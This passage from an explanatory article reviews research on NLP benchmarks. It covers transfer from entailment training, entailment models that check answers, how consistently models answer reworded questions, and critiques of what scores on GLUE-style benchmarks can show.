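| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.5 | 93.2 | 93.1 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 62.1 | 59.8 | 56.8 |

Training on MNLI raised the RTE score by 13.4 points on the development set and 10 points on the test set. But RTE and MNLI are almost the same task in the same format, so this gain is weak evidence that a skill carries over to a different task. QNLI is a better check because it uses MNLI's format and the word "entailment" for a different task. Its score rose 1.1 points on the development set and not at all on the test set.

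One reason could be that QNLI's own 108,000 training pairs left little for MNLI to add. When Phang and colleagues repeated the experiment with only 1,000 training examples per task, training on MNLI first raised QNLI from 77.0% to 79.0% and RTE from 69.0% to 82.7%. So entailment training helps a model recognise answers, but only slightly. WNLI stayed at 56.3%, the score for always giving the same answer, whichever dataset the model trained on first.

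In *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment on a larger scale with RoBERTa. They paired each of 11 first tasks with each of 10 final tasks and averaged three runs of each pair. The table compares MNLI with Cosmos QA, a set of multiple-choice questions about causes and effects in blog stories.

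| Final task | What it asks | RoBERTa alone | MNLI first | Cosmos QA first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | entailed or not | 83.5 | +3.1 | +5.1 |
| MultiRC | which answers to a question about a paragraph are true | 47.4 | +6.5 | +10.1 |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.6 | +1.4 | +1.1 |
| SuperGLUE's Winograd task | whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 67.3 | +0.3 | +2.9 |
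| ReCoRD | which name is missing from a sentence about a news story | 86.0 | −1.6 | −0.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | multiple choice, with no passage | 74.0 | −2.6 | +0.1 |

Entailment training helped most on MultiRC, where a system judges each proposed answer against a text, much as it judges a hypothesis against a premise. It lowered scores on CommonsenseQA, which has no text to draw conclusions from. A shared format wasn't necessary for transfer, since training on Cosmos QA raised RTE scores more than training on MNLI did. That comparison is rough, because RTE's development set has only 278 pairs and the difference is five or six of them.

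Some of these gains probably don't reflect new skills. Pruksachatkun and colleagues also tested their models on a yes-or-no version of the Definite Pronoun Resolution sentences. MNLI training raised the score on these sentences from 81.4 to 88.0, but added almost nothing on SuperGLUE's pronoun task. Training on film reviews, which can't have taught the model much about pronouns, raised the Definite Pronoun Resolution score to 89.3. A more likely cause is that an extra training step makes fine-tuning less likely to fail outright and leave a model that only guesses. Both studies found this effect, which raises the average score even if the model has learned nothing relevant.

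Neither study used QNLI as the first task, so neither shows whether learning QNLI itself helps a model answer questions. The closest evidence comes from work that uses an entailment model inside a question-answering system.

### Entailment models as answer checkers

Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, had an entailment model check another system's answers. Their procedure repairs two weaknesses of the QNLI conversion, which leaves the question as a question and cuts the sentence off from its paragraph:

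1. A question-answering model, trained on Google's Natural Questions dataset, proposes an answer from a passage.
2. A T5 model turns the question and answer into a statement. It learned to do this from the examples that Demszky and colleagues collected.
3. A second T5 model rewrites the sentence containing the answer so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "The series" with "The series The Good Place".
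4. An entailment model decides whether the rewritten sentence supports the statement.

SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. The first model tested on it was a RoBERTa model trained only on MNLI, an entailment dataset. The model rejected 78.5% of the answers proposed for those questions and accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to the others. It hadn't been trained on any SQuAD questions, so it must have learned something from MNLI that applies to question answering.

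Across five question-answering datasets, models trained only on entailment data were poor at identifying which answers to trust, and worse than the question-answering model's own confidence. A checker trained on Natural Questions pairs, converted by the steps above, did about as well as that confidence. Training the checker on both kinds of data and combining its output with the original model's confidence worked best. On the 20% of questions where the combined system was most confident, its F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, was 87.1, against 81.6 for the question-answering model alone.

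Chen and colleagues then read 300 cases counted as errors for their best checker. Only 18 came from the rewriting steps. In 67, the checker had rejected a correct answer that the sentence didn't support. In one of these, the question was who developed the central processing unit and the answer was John von Neumann, but the sentence said only that he had distributed a paper about a computer called the EDVAC. A rule that looks for the answer in the sentence, as QNLI's does, would label that pair as positive, so a model that had learned entailment well would lose points on QNLI for correctly rejecting it.

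### The same question in different words

Current models can take a question in a new format without fine-tuning, so researchers can ask the same question several ways and compare the answers. In the most direct test, *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) rewrote multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each as a true-or-false statement, a sentence with a blank, and an open question. The true-or-false version is the closest to entailment. Accuracy varied a good deal between formats, and models often failed in one format on questions they had answered correctly in another.

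A model that scores lower in a harder format may still have the knowledge. A multiple-choice question shows the model the right answer among the options, while an open question requires the model to produce it. People also do better when they can pick from a list. Score differences are more informative when the task stays the same and only the wording changes.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded factual and mathematical questions without changing their meaning and tested 13 models on them. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly, but individual answers changed much more often, in the worst cases for over 23% of questions. Both can happen because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If rewording turned 12 of 100 answers from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right, 23 answers would change but accuracy would fall by only one percentage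 point. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports similar instability, with models giving two or more different answers to 15–30% of questions on average.

Faghih and colleagues also found that models often got at least one version of a question right, and suggest that the models have the knowledge but don't retrieve it consistently. This is plausible, but getting one version right is an easy standard, because each extra version is another chance to guess correctly.

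How well a model answers a reworded question depends on the kind of rewording. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 groups of five logically equivalent questions. Models correctly answered 94–100% of the rewordings that changed only the surface. Other rewordings required a step of logic, such as the contrapositive, which turns "if the bridge is open, the lights are on" into "if the lights are off, the bridge is closed". GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, got 98.9% of the original questions right but only 72.4% of the contrapositives and 84.6% of the double negations. It was consistent on just 60.3% of the groups. Multiplying 72.4% by 84.6% gives 61%, so those two rewordings could account for nearly all of the inconsistency.

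This matters especially for entailment, because recognising that two statements are equivalent is an entailment problem. A model that had the skill should have answered the reworded questions as well as the originals. Not all models share this weakness. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, was consistent on 96.9% of the groups. GPT-5.4-mini's consistency rose to 85.4% when the researchers had it reason for longer.

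*Brittlebench* (2026) reports that even typos and spacing changes lower the largest models' accuracy by several points, and that commercial frontier models are susceptible too.

### Being right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how far scores fall when a model has to be right on every try and every variant. The Google team wrote short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They made three variants of each task by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the layout, which gave 136 families of four prompts. They ran 18 models six times on every prompt.

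Their strict score is the chance that a model gets four tries at each of the four prompts right, or 16 correct answers in all. If a model got *c* of its six tries at a prompt right, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. A model with no mistakes gets 1 for that prompt. One mistake in six gives 5/15, or a third, and two mistakes give 1/15. The score for the family is the product of its four prompt scores. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 tries at a family therefore has an accuracy of 96% and a strict score of 33%.

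The five models with the highest strict scores scored 96–98% on a single try. Their strict scores averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the strict score.

Some drop was inevitable, because if each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their mistakes clustered on particular prompts. Across the 18 models, roughly half the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times.

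The mistakes cluster much less by family, which is more direct evidence of whether the models have the skill. A model that couldn't count objects should fail all four versions of a counting task. Among the top 12 models, 61–85% of the families with any mistakes had them on only one of the four prompts. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models usually have the ability but don't apply it reliably.

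That seems right for most families, but different models often fail on the same variant, so the mistakes aren't random. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on one prompt, while all 18 together made only 11 mistakes on the other three. Something must make that prompt harder for models, even though the researchers judged the task to be the same.

About 8% of the wrong answers resemble earlier failures on Winograd schemas. In these, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. RoBERTa made a similar mistake when it chose the same noun for both sentences of a Winograd pair.

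The headline scores reflect reading ability less than they appear to. Pictures appear in 58% of the prompts, and misreading a picture caused 73% of the wrong answers. On the text-only families, the top nine models had strict scores between 83% and 97%. The variants keep the same answer format, so the benchmark doesn't test a change from, say, multiple choice to entailment. The researchers kept only prompts that at least one of a panel of earlier models had answered wrongly, so the scores should be lower than on ordinary easy questions.

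People aren't perfectly consistent on these tasks either. Individual raters, working without tools, got 90.8% of the original prompts right. If their mistakes were independent, a person trying each prompt once would get all four in a family right about 68% of the time. This is a rough estimate because Kelly and colleagues didn't give people the variants, but the best models gave 16 right answers more often than that. If imperfect consistency showed that a system lacks a skill, it would show that most people lack it too.

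### What a score can support

These results bear on an argument about what benchmark scores mean. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, hold that if one system clearly beats another on a benchmark, this should be strong evidence that it is better at the task. Bowman was one of GLUE's creators. He and Dahl separate the task, which is a skill shown in a particular format, from the benchmark, which is one dataset with one way of scoring it. Nobody can prove that a benchmark measures its task, they write, but it should at least meet these requirements:

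- It covers the full range of language people use in its subject area.
- It has some plausible way of testing every behaviour the task calls for.
- It is free enough of giveaway cues that a system can't get near human scores without those behaviours.

If a benchmark meets these criteria, a clear gain on it should carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task in the same subject area. QNLI does not meet this standard, because models that did well on it were easily fooled by sentences written to look like answers.

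Bowman and Dahl also want tests big enough to detect small improvements. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but it takes about 100 times as many examples to detect. Chance can move a score of 99% on QNLI's 5,463 test pairs by almost 0.3 points either way, so the gap between RoBERTa's 98.9% and XLNet's 99.0% is too small to show which model is better.

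In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to the broader idea that a collection of tasks can measure language understanding in general. GLUE's creators chose from 30 proposals gathered informally from colleagues, and dropped those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. They did not start from a list of the skills that understanding requires, so a high average shows only that a model can handle those nine tasks. Raji and colleagues also criticize GLUE for mixing knowledge of English with knowledge of the world. A test can cover a fair share of English grammar, but facts about the world are endless.

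They accept that benchmarks are useful, and their history of them makes a good case for shared tests. From the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and translation began using common training data and a neutral scorer. Groups that had been getting results about twice a year could now check an idea every hour and compare it with everyone else's. Converting existing datasets to entailment makes such tests even easier to build and keeps the format the same across them. In a further test of their 36 datasets, Chen and Gao trained models on easier examples of a skill and tested them on harder ones, and the reverse. Models coped with the change on only eight datasets, including simple logic and comparisons, and failed on 21. Since every example was an entailment pair, an unfamiliar answer format can't explain the failures.

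Flawed tests can also put systems in the right order. In Phang and colleagues' test results, BERT beat GPT and GPT beat ELMo on eight of GLUE's nine tasks. On the ninth, WNLI, all three gave the same constant answer. If the scores came mostly from quirks of single datasets, the order should have changed from task to task. In the Google study, ranking the 18 models by a single try gives nearly the same order as the strict score; only two neighbouring pairs change places.

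Rankings become less reliable when models have similar scores or the wording changes. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Mizrahi and colleagues, covering 20 models and 39 tasks, in which paraphrasing the prompts changed the models' order. It also cites work by Sclar and colleagues that found gaps of up to 76 points between equivalent formats. *The Wording Effect* (2026) proposes that researchers publish the worst and best accuracy across rewordings alongside the usual score. If the ranges for two models overlap, results from one phrasing can't settle which is better.

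The strongest claims that people have made from these scores are unsupported because the tests aren't valid measures of such broad abilities. In January 2021, Microsoft called its DeBERTa model's above-human score on SuperGLUE "an important milestone toward general AI", but neither the choice of tasks nor the quality of the human baselines supports that. Similarly, 99% on QNLI doesn't show that a model reads better than people, and 90% on WNLI doesn't show that it has common sense. An invalid test can't prove that a skill is absent either, so BERT's failure on WNLI doesn't prove that it couldn't resolve pronouns.

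Scores on these datasets are still useful for comparing models, despite the cues the datasets contain. RoBERTa beat BERT on both QNLI and pronoun resolution when the two used the same format. Such comparisons work only when every model does the same task, because a change of format alone can move a model's score by more than the gap between many rivals. A ranking that mixes formats partly reflects which team chose the better one.
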